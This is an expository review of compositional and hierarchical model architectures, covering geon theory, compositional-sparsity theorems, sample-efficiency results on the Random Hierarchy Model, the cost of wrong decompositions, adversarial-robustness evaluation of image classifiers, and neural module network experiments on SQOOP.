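# Compositional and Hierarchical Model Architectures: Interpretability, Robustness and the Cost of a Built-In Decomposition

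## What compositional and hierarchical models are, and what is claimed for them

A compositional model is a machine-learning model that represents an input as a combination of parts and reuses those parts for other inputs. A computer receives a photograph of a bicycle as a grid of pixels, each a few numbers for colour and brightness, with nothing to mark where the bicycle begins. A person would describe the same photograph as two wheels, a frame and a set of handlebars, joined in a certain way. This description is much shorter, and most of it can be reused for other objects, since cars and prams also have wheels and scooters have handlebars.

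A decomposition is a division into parts, such as a bicycle's wheels, frame and handlebars, together with the way those parts connect. A mechanic might divide the same bicycle into steering, brakes and drivetrain instead. A model is hierarchical when its parts combine into larger parts over two or more levels, as spokes, hub and rim make a wheel, and wheels and frame make a bicycle. Researchers also call a model hierarchical when a slower level of computation directs a faster one. A module, such as a wheel detector, is a component with its own parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that the designer intends to do one job and to be reused.

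Any finite set of photographs is consistent with many different rules for telling bicycles from other things. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to some of those rules rather than others. A model built out of wheel and frame detectors has a strong inductive bias. Every learner needs some bias, or it would have no basis for classifying a new picture.

### How much the designer fixes in advance

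Designs differ in how far they commit to parts before training. Part supervision, the lightest commitment, changes only the training labels. Annotators mark the wheels and frame as well as labelling the whole object "bicycle", and the network learns to predict both. Some designs go further and include a wheel module, a frame module and a rule for combining their outputs, all with fixed connections. Others keep the modules but compute the connections separately for each input, which is called routing, so the same wheel module can contribute to recognising a bicycle in one photograph and a car in another. A general network has layers but no component assigned to any part, so it represents wheels only if training leads it to.

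Fixed modules with fixed connections are a fully fixed decomposition. Routed modules have a learned decomposition, but the designer still sets how many modules there are and often how many levels, so the structure can still be wrong for the data. With part supervision, the part labels only guide learning if the classifier can use any feature of the image, but the decomposition is fixed if the classifier has to compute the class from the predicted parts alone. In that case the designer's list of parts is built into the architecture. Fu and Sridharan (2026) note in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* that such "concept layers" often need predefined concepts and people to annotate them, which moves much of the modelling work from the machine to humans.

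Real systems mix these options. In a simulated household, Fu and Sridharan's own agent has to work out which object a user means by "place a fruit on the table" when there are apples, oranges and bananas. Its lowest level is a fixed list of attributes that people have validated, such as having a soft interior. The agent derives its higher-level concepts from data on which attributes occur together and what the user has chosen before.

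### From geons to neural networks

The best-known version of the idea comes from psychology. In *Recognition-by-Components*, Biederman (1987) proposed that people recognise an object by splitting its image at deep concavities and matching each piece to one of 36 simple volumes, called geons, such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones. He distinguished geons by five properties of edges, chosen because they mostly stay the same when the viewpoint changes: curvature, collinearity, symmetry, parallelism and whether edges end at a common point. The arrangement of the parts matters as much as the parts themselves. An arc attached to the side of a cylinder makes a cup, but the same arc across the top makes a pail.

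A small vocabulary of parts is appealing because it can describe a very large number of objects. Biederman counted 57.6 ways to join two geons (an average, since "above" and "below" don't apply to every object), which gives 36 × 36 × 57.6, or about 74,600, two-geon objects. A third geon raises the count to 154 million, far more than the 30,000 objects he generously estimated a person can readily tell apart. He also showed 48 people line drawings for a tenth of a second. When objects that need six or nine components appeared with only three or four, viewers still named almost 90% of them correctly. This is decent evidence that people can recognise objects from a few parts, but not that they use these particular parts. Biederman conceded that none of his experiments tested the set of 36, or even whether the number has a limit.

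A more mathematical line of work began with Stuart Geman's group at Brown University. In 1996, Bienenstock, Geman and Potter's *Compositionality, MDL Priors, and Object Recognition* described objects as trees built by composition rules. Each rule specifies which labelled pieces may join and in what relative positions. For example, two black pixels side by side may form a short horizontal line, lines and pixels may form a curve, and so on. The paper chose among rival interpretations of an image by description length, the number of bits needed to encode the image. In an image of N × N pixels with three labels (point, horizontal line, vertical line), two separate pixels take 2 × (log₂ 3 + log₂ N²) bits, while one horizontal line covering both takes log₂ 3 + log₂ (N(N − 1)) bits. For a 100 × 100 image, that is about 30 bits for the separate pixels and 15 for the line.

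Under the same accounting, every extra label makes the code for every object a little longer, so a rule for a combination that seldom occurs adds more length than it removes. Bienenstock and his co-authors reported "quite encouraging" results from a trial on handwritten characters, but their paper has no accuracy figures.

In both of these schemes, people defined the parts by hand. In *Towards Scalable Representations of Object Categories*, Fidler and Leonardis (2007) had a program learn them from images, composing simple features into larger shapes that many categories share. Adding a category then took only a few new parts in the higher layers. In *Evaluating multi-class learning strategies in a hierarchical framework for object detection*, Fidler, Boben and Leonardis (2009) noted that detectors specialised for one class usually perform best, while shared representations save computing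 time but are complex to train. In another paper, on learning a vocabulary of shapes, Fidler and colleagues called neural networks "conceptually very different" from compositional representations.

That separation ended when researchers began to represent parts inside neural networks. They have done this with concept layers, classifiers that segment an object before labeling it, and capsule networks. In a capsule network, small groups of neurons represent parts, and routing assigns those parts to wholes.

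### Three claims and an objection

In their survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2024) claim that models with built-in knowledge or brain-inspired designs are easier for people to understand, harder to fool with adversarial attacks, and able to learn from less data. They acknowledge that brain-inspired networks lag far behind conventional ones in overall accuracy.

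Compositional and hierarchical models are said to be easier to understand because people can read their intermediate steps. If a model identifies two wheels, a frame and handlebars before it outputs "bicycle", a person can trace a wrong answer to the part that failed. This works only if the value labelled "wheel" tracks wheels and the final answer depends on it, and labelling a module doesn't guarantee either.

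The argument for robustness is that a compositional model can check the parts against the whole. An attacker who wants a bicycle classified as an ostrich has to change more than the final label, because wheels and a frame don't add up to an ostrich and the mismatch would reveal the attack. By Biederman's figures, even someone who knew 90,000 objects would use less than a tenth of one percent of the possible three-geon arrangements, so corrupting a single part will usually produce an arrangement that matches no known object. Bienenstock and his co-authors compared this sparseness to an error-correcting code. But the argument assumes that the attacker can't corrupt several parts consistently. A single small change may shift all the parts together if one network computes them from the same pixels.

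The simplest claim is that compositional models need less data. A wheel detector trained on bicycles can be reused for prams without retraining, so each new class needs fewer examples. Theorists have quantified this reduction exactly for functions that actually have the assumed structure.

A strong bias helps when it is right, but the objection is that it may be wrong. The model may then be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters can express the true relation in the data, and more data won't fix that. For example, a bicycle seen from directly behind is a thin upright wheel with a bar across the top, so a rule that requires two wheels and a frame will miss it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this approach assumes the relations between parts and whole can be detected in every view from which a person would recognise the object. Biederman limited his theory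 to things with definite boundaries and left out water, sand and snow, which he thought people identify by texture and colour. Geons also work poorly for some objects that do have definite boundaries, such as apples and pears.

Sutton (2019) stated the objection in general form in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued from 70 years of AI research that methods which exploit growing computing power beat methods which encode what people know. Building in knowledge helps for a while, he wrote, but then progress levels off and a general method overtakes the knowledge-based one. In chess, programs built on human understanding lost to programs that relied on deep search, and the same happened in Go some 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems with hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract. His list of discarded ideas in vision includes "generalized cylinders", which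 are closely related to geons.

Sutton's evidence is about performance. It doesn't bear directly on whether a model is readable or hard to attack, so those two of the three claims could still hold. He also grants that modern vision networks keep convolution, a built-in form of reuse that applies one small filter at every position in an image. So the disagreement is over how much structure to build in, and which kind. Experiments can check one prediction from his essay, that the advantage of built-in parts should shrink as data and computing power grow. This prediction applies least to Fu and Sridharan's agent, because it has only a short history of one user to learn from and more computing power won't lengthen that history.

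### Adversarial examples and how to test a defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. In Mumuni and Mumuni's example, faint noise added to a photograph of a truck led a classifier to label it an ostrich, though a person would see no change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal definition, which requires that the altered input lie within a distance ε of the original and that the model misclassify it. The distance is most often the largest change to any single pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the common limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every pixel by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range.

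The standard attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a small random change. It computes which direction of change in each pixel would raise the model's error, takes a step that way, trims any pixel that has gone past the limit, and repeats. Adversarial training runs this attack during training. In the notation of Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, slightly simplified, the goal is

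min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with no entry of δ larger than ε.

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change, θ the model's parameters and L the error. The inner step finds the worst change, and the outer step adjusts the model to withstand it. With the usual ten attack steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one.

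In a patch attack, the attacker can change the pixels in one small region as much as they like but can't change the rest, as if they had put a sticker on a bicycle. In theory, this is the best case for a model built from parts, because a sticker over one wheel leaves the other wheel and the handlebars visible. Good results against patches are therefore little evidence of robustness to faint changes spread over the whole image.

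Defended models are judged on clean accuracy, measured on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy, measured under a specified attack of a given strength. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the most robust model under the 8/255 limit had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model reached 99.5% on clean images. A part-based model that is claimed to be robust should be compared with adversarially trained models like these, not only with an undefended network. Its robust accuracy should also be judged against a ceiling below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would also level off near 90% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, because the attack changes about one in ten so much that the original label no longer fits.

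Some papers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. A model with a lower attack success rate can still have lower accuracy under attack. For example, if one model's accuracy falls from 95% to 57% under attack and another's falls from 60% to 42%, the attack success rate is 40% for the first and 30% for the second, although the first is still right more often.

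The attacker in the test must also know how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues borrow this principle from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the algorithm and lacks only the key. If the attacker does not know how the defence works, it can look strong merely because it breaks the attacker's tools. One published defence kept only the largest outputs in each layer and set the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input made the outputs jump and the gradient became useless. The adversarial examples still existed, and an attacker can find them by replacing the abrupt step with a smooth approximation or by querying the model without using gradients. Researchers call this failure gradient masking, and routing that switches abruptly between modules could cause it unintentionally.

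In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the inventors of nearly all of them had already tested them with attacks meant to fit the defence. One of the thirteen relied on error-correcting codes, which is a reason to doubt that redundancy alone will protect a model. They also found that an attacker often needs to defeat only one or two components of a defence that has many, which is relevant to modular designs generally.

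Standard tools have improved robustness testing. AutoAttack combines four different attacks and needs no tuning. *Auto-ART*, a 2026 review of robustness testing, reports that when AutoAttack's creators re-tested more than 50 defended models, they found lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than ten points. Tramèr and colleagues maintain, however, that no automatic attack can replace one designed for the defence at hand, so passing AutoAttack is only a minimum for an unusual architecture.

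### What the different kinds of evidence can show

A theorem can establish exactly how many examples a correct decomposition saves in every case that meets the theorem's assumptions, but not whether photographs meet them. Artificial tasks avoid this problem because the experimenter knows the true parts and can deliberately give the model a right or wrong decomposition. However, success on these tasks may not carry over to data whose parts nobody knows. In attack tests, one successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but an attack may fail only because the attacker didn't try hard enough.

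Ablation, which removes or replaces one component and measures the change, is the most direct way to test whether the structure is responsible for a result. However, removing a module also removes parameters and computation, and either loss could explain a drop in performance. Comparisons across data and model size test Sutton's prediction, but only over the range that researchers have tried. For interpretability, the useful tests measure whether people can use the parts to predict or correct the model's behaviour, which is a harder standard than whether the parts look sensible. Studies of ordinary networks can show whether parts emerge without a designer, but finding a wheel detector in a general network doesn't establish that the network uses it to recognise bicycles.

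## Theory: what a correct decomposition saves and what a wrong one costs

Learning a function gets harder very quickly as the number of inputs grows. If a smooth function takes one number between 0 and 1, about ten evenly spaced measurements are enough to estimate it to within 0.1. With two inputs, the same spacing needs a grid of 100 points, and with eight inputs it needs 100 million. Mathematicians call this the curse of dimensionality. A photograph classifier has thousands of inputs, so no one could learn it by filling in a grid. Learning is possible only because the functions we want to learn have some special structure.

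Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this structure is compositional. They call a function of d inputs compositionally sparse if it is a composition of simpler functions that each take at most c inputs, where c is a small constant. The number of simpler functions can grow no faster than a polynomial in d, such as d² or d³. Such a function can be drawn as a graph, with the inputs at the bottom, the output at the top and a node for each simpler function. With eight inputs and c = 2, the graph could be a tree in which four nodes each combine two inputs, two nodes each combine two of those results, and the top node combines the remaining two to give the output.

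### The saving in parameters

Danhofer and colleagues restate a 2017 theorem by Tomaso Poggio and co-authors on how large a network must be to approximate a compositionally sparse function to within an error ε. A shallow network, with a single hidden layer, needs on the order of ε^(−d) parameters, and no better general bound is possible. A deep network whose connections mirror the function's graph needs on the order of dε^(−2).

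For d = 8 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the shallow network needs 0.1^(−8), or about 100 million, parameters, and the deep one needs 8 × 0.1^(−2), or 800. With 16 inputs, the shallow network needs 10 million billion and the deep one 1,600. The difference again comes from the grid, because a node with two inputs needs only 10 × 10 points and the tree has about as many nodes as inputs. The exponent 2 is the number of inputs per node, so three-input nodes would need on the order of ε^(−3) parameters each. The nodes also have to be reasonably smooth, since an error at the bottom of the tree feeds into every node above it.

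This theorem compares a shallow network with a deep one, so it explains why depth helps, although it is often taken as an argument for built-in parts. A large enough general deep network contains the tree-shaped network as a special case, because training could set the unneeded connections to zero. The theorem therefore gives a fixed decomposition an advantage over a general deep network only in size, not in what it can represent.

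### A decomposition always exists, but which one?

Danhofer and colleagues also prove that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. A function is efficiently computable if some program computes it in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Any such program can be rewritten as a circuit of logic gates, with only slightly more gates than the program takes steps. A gate with k inputs can then be replaced by a tree of k − 1 two-input gates, so a 12-input AND becomes 11 two-input ANDs. The resulting circuit is a graph of the required kind.

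This covers nearly every function that anyone would want a machine to learn, so a designer can't use the property to identify which problems will suit a built-in decomposition. The proof also starts from a program that computes the function, and someone who already had a program for recognising bicycles wouldn't need to train a network. The decomposition isn't unique either. For example, one can pair four bits in any way to find out whether an odd number of them are 1. Danhofer and colleagues say it is an open question which of the many possible decompositions a trained network ends up with.

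Finding a decomposition from examples can be infeasible even when a small one exists. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, which relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to invert. From such functions one can build others that are quick to compute with a secret key but whose outputs look random to anyone without it. A learning program that could predict new outputs from old ones would break the cryptography. So under this assumption, there are small circuits that no efficient algorithm can learn from inputs and outputs alone, whatever kind of model it uses.

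That is a worst case, and it probably doesn't apply to photographs, which aren't encrypted. Danhofer and colleagues point to several families of compositional functions that are easy to learn, and show that any efficiently computable function becomes learnable if there is a training set for each of the simple functions in one of its decompositions. This is the strongest theoretical argument for part supervision, since a label that marks a wheel is a training example for an intermediate node, although annotators have to know which nodes to label.

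### The saving in training examples

How much data a model needs depends on more than its number of parameters. To study this, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, invented the Random Hierarchy Model, a recipe for artificial data with a known tree. The recipe starts with one of n_c class labels and replaces it with one of m different groups of s high-level features, chosen at random. It replaces each of those features in the same way with one of m groups of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels, which produces a string of d = s^L symbols. The learner gets only the string and its class. Groups that stand for the same feature are called synonyms. The recipe draws the replacement rules at random beforehand, with the restriction that no group may stand for two different features.

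Deep networks learned these tasks from about

P* ≈ n_c × m^L

examples, where P* is the size of training set at which the error falls below a tenth of the error from random guessing. Shallow networks needed a number proportional to the whole set of possible strings, which is n_c × m^((d−1)/(s−1)). With ten classes, ten synonyms, three levels and groups of two, the strings have eight symbols. The formula then gives 10 × 10³ = 10,000 examples for a deep network, out of 10 × 10⁷ = 100 million possible strings.

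The formula comes from working out how many examples a learner needs to recognise synonyms by counting. Within any class, groups of symbols that stand for the same feature are equally common, while groups that stand for different features usually aren't. If v is the number of different symbols at each level, there are mv possible groups at any one position. The m^L ways of writing out a class at that position are spread over these groups, so each group appears in about m^L/(mv) of them. The signal is the chance difference in frequency between groups, which has a relative size of about 1/√(m^L/(mv)). In a training set of P examples, about P/(n_c × mv) combine a given class with a given group, so the counts have relative noise of about 1/√(P/(n_c × mv)). The learner can detect the signal once the noise has fallen to the same size, which happens at P = n_c × m^L, with the vocabulary size v cancelling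 out.

Much of this evidence was experimental, but Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) have since proved the positive half in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. They show that a deep convolutional network, trained one layer at a time, learns such a task from roughly m^L examples under mild conditions on the rules. The designer has to know s in advance so that each layer can group the right symbols, but the network still has to learn the rules. The proof relies on the class label being correlated with the low-level parts, which lets the first layer learn something useful before the layers above it do.

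Without that correlation, the right tree doesn't help. Cagnetta and colleagues made a version of the data in which each group of symbols appeared equally often in every class. Convolutional networks whose layers matched the tree stayed close to random guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. Built-in parts speed up learning only if each part is some evidence for the answer by itself, as a wheel is for a bicycle.

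The main saving doesn't require a built-in tree either, since deep fully connected networks, which have none, gave similar results on the original data. Cagnetta and colleagues also applied their formula to the ten classes of CIFAR-10. With three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, it predicts roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is about what modern networks need. But they chose those numbers of levels and synonyms as reasonable values, and the predicted range is so wide that the match is weak evidence for the formula.

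### What a matched architecture adds

A built-in tree can still make learning faster. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of data but trained networks to predict the last symbol of each string from the others. It compared a convolutional network built to match the tree with a transformer, in which every position can draw on every other. The theory predicts that as the training data grows, the convolutional network's excess loss (its loss above the lowest possible value) falls with an exponent twice as large as the transformer's. In one experiment, with 16 symbols and four synonyms, quadrupling the data should halve the transformer's excess loss and cut the convolutional network's to a quarter. The training curves agreed with the theory.

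A convolutional network differs from a transformer in two ways. Each unit is connected only to neighbouring symbols, and the same filter is used at every position. To separate the two effects, Cagnetta and colleagues trained a third network with local connections but a different filter for each position. It kept up with the convolutional network for the first two stages of learning, then slowed to the transformer's rate. So the convolutional network's later advantage came mainly from sharing filters, not from having the correct connections. Once a shared filter has learned which groups of symbols are synonyms at one position, the network can use this at every position. Danhofer and colleagues credit the success of convolutional networks to their local connections, but they are discussing which functions a network can compute and how well it generalises, not how fast it learns.

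The most dramatic claim about sample efficiency comes from Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*. In their analysis, the number of examples that a general network needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the task, while for a suitable modular network it doesn't depend on the dimension at all. Their target is a sum of k functions,

y(x) = [y₁(U₁ᵀx) + … + y_k(U_kᵀx)] / √k,

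where each U_j is a projection that reduces the full input x to a few numbers. The modular network has the same form, so each of its modules solves a low-dimensional problem however long x is.

These results depend heavily on their assumptions. Boopathy and colleagues treat a network's output as a linear function of its parameters, as much of the theory in this area does. They also assume, following earlier work, that a target's complexity grows exponentially with the dimension of its input, which is why the general network needs exponentially many training examples. The theory adds the modules' outputs together, so it doesn't cover modules that feed into one another. In their experiments, the number of examples modular networks needed still rose with dimension, which they attribute to the difficulty of training such networks.

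A correct hierarchy can save memory as well as data. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits of Reasoning* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) studies artificial texts generated by a tree. In one version, every node is +1 or −1 and usually has the same value as the node above it, and the text is the bottom row. The paper's scaling laws concern context length, meaning how much of the preceding text a model can use, not the number of training examples. A model with a short context writes locally plausible passages, but the text as a whole drifts. For a text of length n, a model that relies on context alone needs a context proportional to n to get even simple overall statistics right. A model that also stores information about the nodes above its current position needs only about log n bits of memory to reproduce the language exactly.

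In the experiments, transformers with such notes matched the statistics of texts 6,561 symbols long using a context of only 64 tokens. But Gaitonde and colleagues had written the correct notes into the training data and added punctuation to mark where each branch of the tree ended, so the result is about how useful the right hierarchy is to a model that has been given it.

### A wrong tree on four bits

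All of these savings depend on having the right tree, and a very small example is enough to show what happens with the wrong one. Let the target be

f = (x1 AND x3) XOR (x2 AND x4),

where each x is 0 or 1, and XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A tree that pairs x1 with x3 and x2 with x4 represents f exactly. Each pair's node computes an AND and passes one bit up, and the top node computes the XOR.

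Suppose the designer instead pairs x1 with x2 and x3 with x4, again with one bit per pair. The table gives the value of f for all 16 inputs.

| x1 x2 | x3 x4 = 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The node for x1 and x2 can send only a 0 or a 1, so it sorts the four rows of the table into two groups. The top node receives the same value from it for every row in a group, so it gives those rows the same answers. But any two rows differ in exactly two columns. If the node makes two groups of two rows, each group therefore causes at least two errors, four in all. If it groups three rows and leaves one alone, the three rows disagree in three columns, and the best answer in each of those columns matches the majority and is wrong for one row, which makes three errors. Putting all four rows together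 makes six.

So the wrong tree misclassifies at least 3 of the 16 inputs, or 18.75%, however much data it trains on. It can reach this minimum with (x1 OR x2) AND (x3 OR x4), which is wrong only on 0110, 1001 and 1111. This misspecification could go unnoticed for a while, because the tree would perfectly fit a training set without those three inputs.

Letting each pair pass two bits removes the error, because the top node then receives all four inputs and can compute any function of them, including f. But the top node now needs a table of 16 entries, as many as a model with no tree, so the decomposition no longer saves anything. The correct tree needs only three tables of four entries each.

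### Approximation error and estimation error

The two trees fail in different ways, which statisticians call approximation error and estimation error. Approximation error is the error that remains even with the best possible parameter values. Estimation error is the additional error that comes from estimating those values from a limited set of examples. More data reduces estimation error but not approximation error.

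A plain table of 16 entries has no approximation error, but it has the worst possible estimation error. Its training examples don't constrain the other entries, so it needs all 16. A tree that passes one bit per pair can express only 520 of the 65,536 possible functions of four bits, and this restriction lets a learner infer entries missing from its training data. With the correct pairing, eight examples are enough to determine f: the four inputs with x1 = x3 = 0, the three others with x2 = x4 = 0, and 1111. A tree with the wrong pairing can also express 520 functions, but f isn't one of them.

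Suppose the plain table guesses at random on inputs outside its training set. It will get half of these wrong on average, so after ten examples it will make three errors on average, the same number as the wrong tree at its best. From the eleventh example on, the table makes fewer errors on average than the tree. A wrong decomposition can therefore be a good choice while data is scarce but become a bad one as data grows, which is the pattern Sutton described in the history of AI.

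A model can also fail in a third way, usually called optimisation error, in which it can express the right function and has enough data to identify it, but training still does not find it. The cryptographic result is an example, as are the matched networks that stayed near random guessing when Cagnetta and colleagues removed the correlations. In modular designs, optimisation error can make a correct decomposition look wrong.

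### How much a wrong tree costs in larger models

The problem in the four-bit example gets much worse as the number of bits grows. Suppose there are 40 bits, with x1 paired with x21, x2 with x22 and so on, and the target is the XOR of the 20 ANDs. A tree with the right pairs still passes one bit from each pair. A tree that first collects x1 to x20 on one side and x21 to x40 on the other has to pass all 20 bits from each side, so each side must distinguish about a million cases.

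Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?*, turned this into a general condition. They studied a tree-shaped network in which each node passes up R numbers, and used entanglement, a measure from quantum physics, to describe how strongly the target links the inputs on the two sides of each split in the tree. If the target is written as a table, as above, with one side's inputs along the rows and the other side's along the columns, entanglement depends on how many independent row patterns the table contains and how evenly they contribute. The network can fit the target if and only if entanglement is low at every split, roughly no higher than ln R.

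For the four-bit function, with its outputs written as +1 and −1, the measure is 0 between the correct pairs because every row of the table is the same pattern or its negative. Between the wrong pairs it is ln 4, the maximum for a table of this size. The wrong tree therefore needs R = 4, which is the earlier two-bit repair in different notation.

Designers of image networks face the same choice when they decide which pixels the network combines first. Cohen and Shashua (2016), in *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry*, analysed a simplified convolutional network that combines values by multiplying them. If it merges neighbouring patches first, as image networks normally do, a network of moderate size can express very complex dependence between neighbours, but only limited dependence between, say, the left and right halves of the picture. Expressing complex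 dependence between the halves would require an exponentially large network. Merging each patch first with the one at its mirrored position reverses this. The usual order works because nearby pixels in photographs are more closely related than distant ones, so this fixed decomposition suits the data.

Alexander and colleagues found that searching for the arrangement with the lowest entanglement takes too much computation, but that an approximate search based on correlations substantially improved the accuracy of common networks on several datasets. So a designer can use an approximate search instead of fixing the tree by hand or having no tree.

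A recent experiment on real text suggests that the choice of tree may matter less when the nodes are wide. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) trained language models called tree-grams, which merge neighbouring words along a fixed tree and pass up to 1,024 numbers per node. They tried seven trees on a collection of simple stories, and with proper tuning all seven reached nearly the same loss (1.847 and 1.805 for two of them). When the model could choose among 36,720 trees, it settled on a few, but which ones depended on the random starting point, so the choice didn't reveal a true structure.

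These results do not show that a wrong tree is harmless. All seven trees merged neighbours, so none was as badly wrong as the second pairing of the four bits. Tree-grams did better than shallow transformers of the same size on short contexts, but they fell behind deep transformers once the context was longer than about eight tokens. The fixed tree may be the cause, although Das and colleagues think it could be that nobody has yet worked out how to train these models well.

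### What the theorems assume

The sample-size results are for data much tidier than photographs. In the Random Hierarchy Model, every feature has exactly s parts, and the parts are never hidden and never overlap. Each group of symbols also stands for only one feature, so a network can identify features from the bottom up without using context. In a photograph, a dark disc may be a wheel, a plate or a hole, and often only the rest of the scene shows which.

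None of these results proves that a compositional model resists adversarial examples. The parameter bounds show that a good network exists, but an attacker targets the one that training produced. The sample-size results concern average error on strings that the recipe generates, whereas an attacker looks for the worst input and can use strings the recipe would never generate. Even a perfect classifier for the Random Hierarchy Model may change its output when a single symbol changes, because that change can alter the correct class.

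They don't prove that the parts are readable either. The gates in the proof about efficient computation come from translating a program into a circuit, so they need not correspond to anything a person has a word for. Ren and colleagues point out that when the intermediate symbols are hidden, recovering the exact rules is generally impossible, and their network learns substitutes that work equally well. The same thing happens with four bits. If both lower nodes in the correct tree compute NOT AND instead of AND, the top node's XOR still gives the correct answer on all 16 inputs, but a person who had labelled the first node "x1 and x3 are both on" would misread it every time.

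## Experiments on artificial tasks whose true structure is known

On an artificial task, experimenters choose the parts and the rules for combining them, so they know the true decomposition. They can train several models on the same examples, with the true decomposition built into one, a wrong decomposition built into another, and a third left to learn the decomposition from the examples. If the model with the true decomposition does much better than the one that had to learn it, training is bad at discovering structure. If it does much better than the model with the wrong decomposition, building in the wrong structure substantially hurts performance.

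### How a neural module network answers a question

Much of this work uses neural module networks, which Jacob Andreas and co-authors introduced in 2016 for answering questions about images. Such a network connects its modules differently for each question. An example question, about a picture of scattered letters, is "Is there an A left of a B?"

The network first turns the question into a layout, which is a plan of which modules to use and how to connect them. Here the plan has a module for finding A, a module for finding B, and a "left of" module that receives the outputs of both. An ordinary convolutional network converts the picture into a grid of features. Each finding module turns this grid into a new one that ideally marks where its letter is. The "left of" module combines the two new grids, and a small classifier turns the result into yes or no. For "Is there an A above a C?", the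 network reuses the module for finding A and connects it, along with a module for finding C, to an "above" module.

Only the final answers have labels, so the module for A will learn to mark where the As are only if this helps the whole network answer correctly.

Choosing a layout for each question is a form of routing. Andreas and his co-authors derived the layout from a grammatical analysis of the question. Later versions used a network to predict the layout, but that network first had to be trained on several thousand correct layouts.

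### Trees and chains on unseen pairs

In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) tested whether such models can answer questions about object combinations missing from their training data. In their dataset, SQOOP, each picture contains five objects chosen from 26 letters and 10 digits. Each question asks whether one object is left of, right of, above or below another, which gives 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions.

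In the hardest version, each object appears as the first item in a question with only one partner. If A's partner is B, the model trains on questions about whether A is left of B or above B, but never on whether A is left of C. The million training examples use only 36 × 4 = 144 different questions, and the test covers the other 4,896. Easier versions give each object 2, 4, 8 or 18 partners. When the correct answer to "Is there an A left of a B?" is no, the picture still contains an A to the left of some other object and a B to the right of another, so the model can't answer by checking only one of the two objects.

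Bahdanau and his co-authors built every module network from three modules of the same general kind, one for each of the two objects and one for the relation. In the tree layout, both object modules receive the picture and pass their outputs to the relation module. In the chain layout, the first object module receives the picture, the second receives only the first one's output, and the relation module receives only the second one's output.

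The tree answered questions about unseen pairs almost perfectly, even in the hardest version. The chain did barely better than guessing, and it still failed badly when each object had 18 partners in training, which covers about half of all questions. Five chains trained the same way hardly agreed with each other on the test questions.

However, the chain learned the task easily when its training data included every pair. It is therefore not misspecified, unlike the wrong tree on four bits, which no amount of data could fix. It can express the right answer, but with few pairs in training it learns a different function that fits the same examples. A likely reason is that only its first module sees the picture. If A is always paired with B in training, that module can pass on only the positions of As and Bs, so the later modules lack the information to answer a question about A and C. Consistent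 with this explanation, Bahdanau and colleagues found that giving all three modules direct access to the picture raised the chain's performance to about the level of general networks.

They compared the module networks with four general ones. Two of these never learned the task properly. The other two were FiLM, in which the question rescales the features at each layer, and MAC, which repeatedly attends to parts of the question and the picture. Both had error rates below 1% when trained on all pairs, but on the hardest version the error rate was 34.7% for FiLM and 13.7% for MAC. In 3 of 15 runs, however, MAC's error rate was only about 0.5%. In those runs, one of its units focused on the first object's name and another on the second's, so a general network can find the right division by itself, but not reliably.

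The comparison isn't entirely fair to the general networks. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) repeated it in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* and again found that the module networks did better, but pointed out that the experimenter had given them the best layout. Comparing the tree with the chain is a fairer test of built-in structure, because both use the same modules and differ only in how the modules are connected.

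### When the layout has to be learned

If a person has to supply the layout, the method works only on problems that the person already understands. Bahdanau and his co-authors therefore let training choose between the tree and the chain. The model started with some probability of using the tree, and training adjusted this probability along with everything else. They tried "Find" modules, in which the word only rescales features inside a shared network, and "Residual" modules, in which the word sets all the parameters. The table gives average results for the hardest version.

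| Module | Tree probability at start | Tree probability at end | Errors on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.9% |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6% |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2% |
| Find | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.5% |
| Find | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| Find | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.4% |

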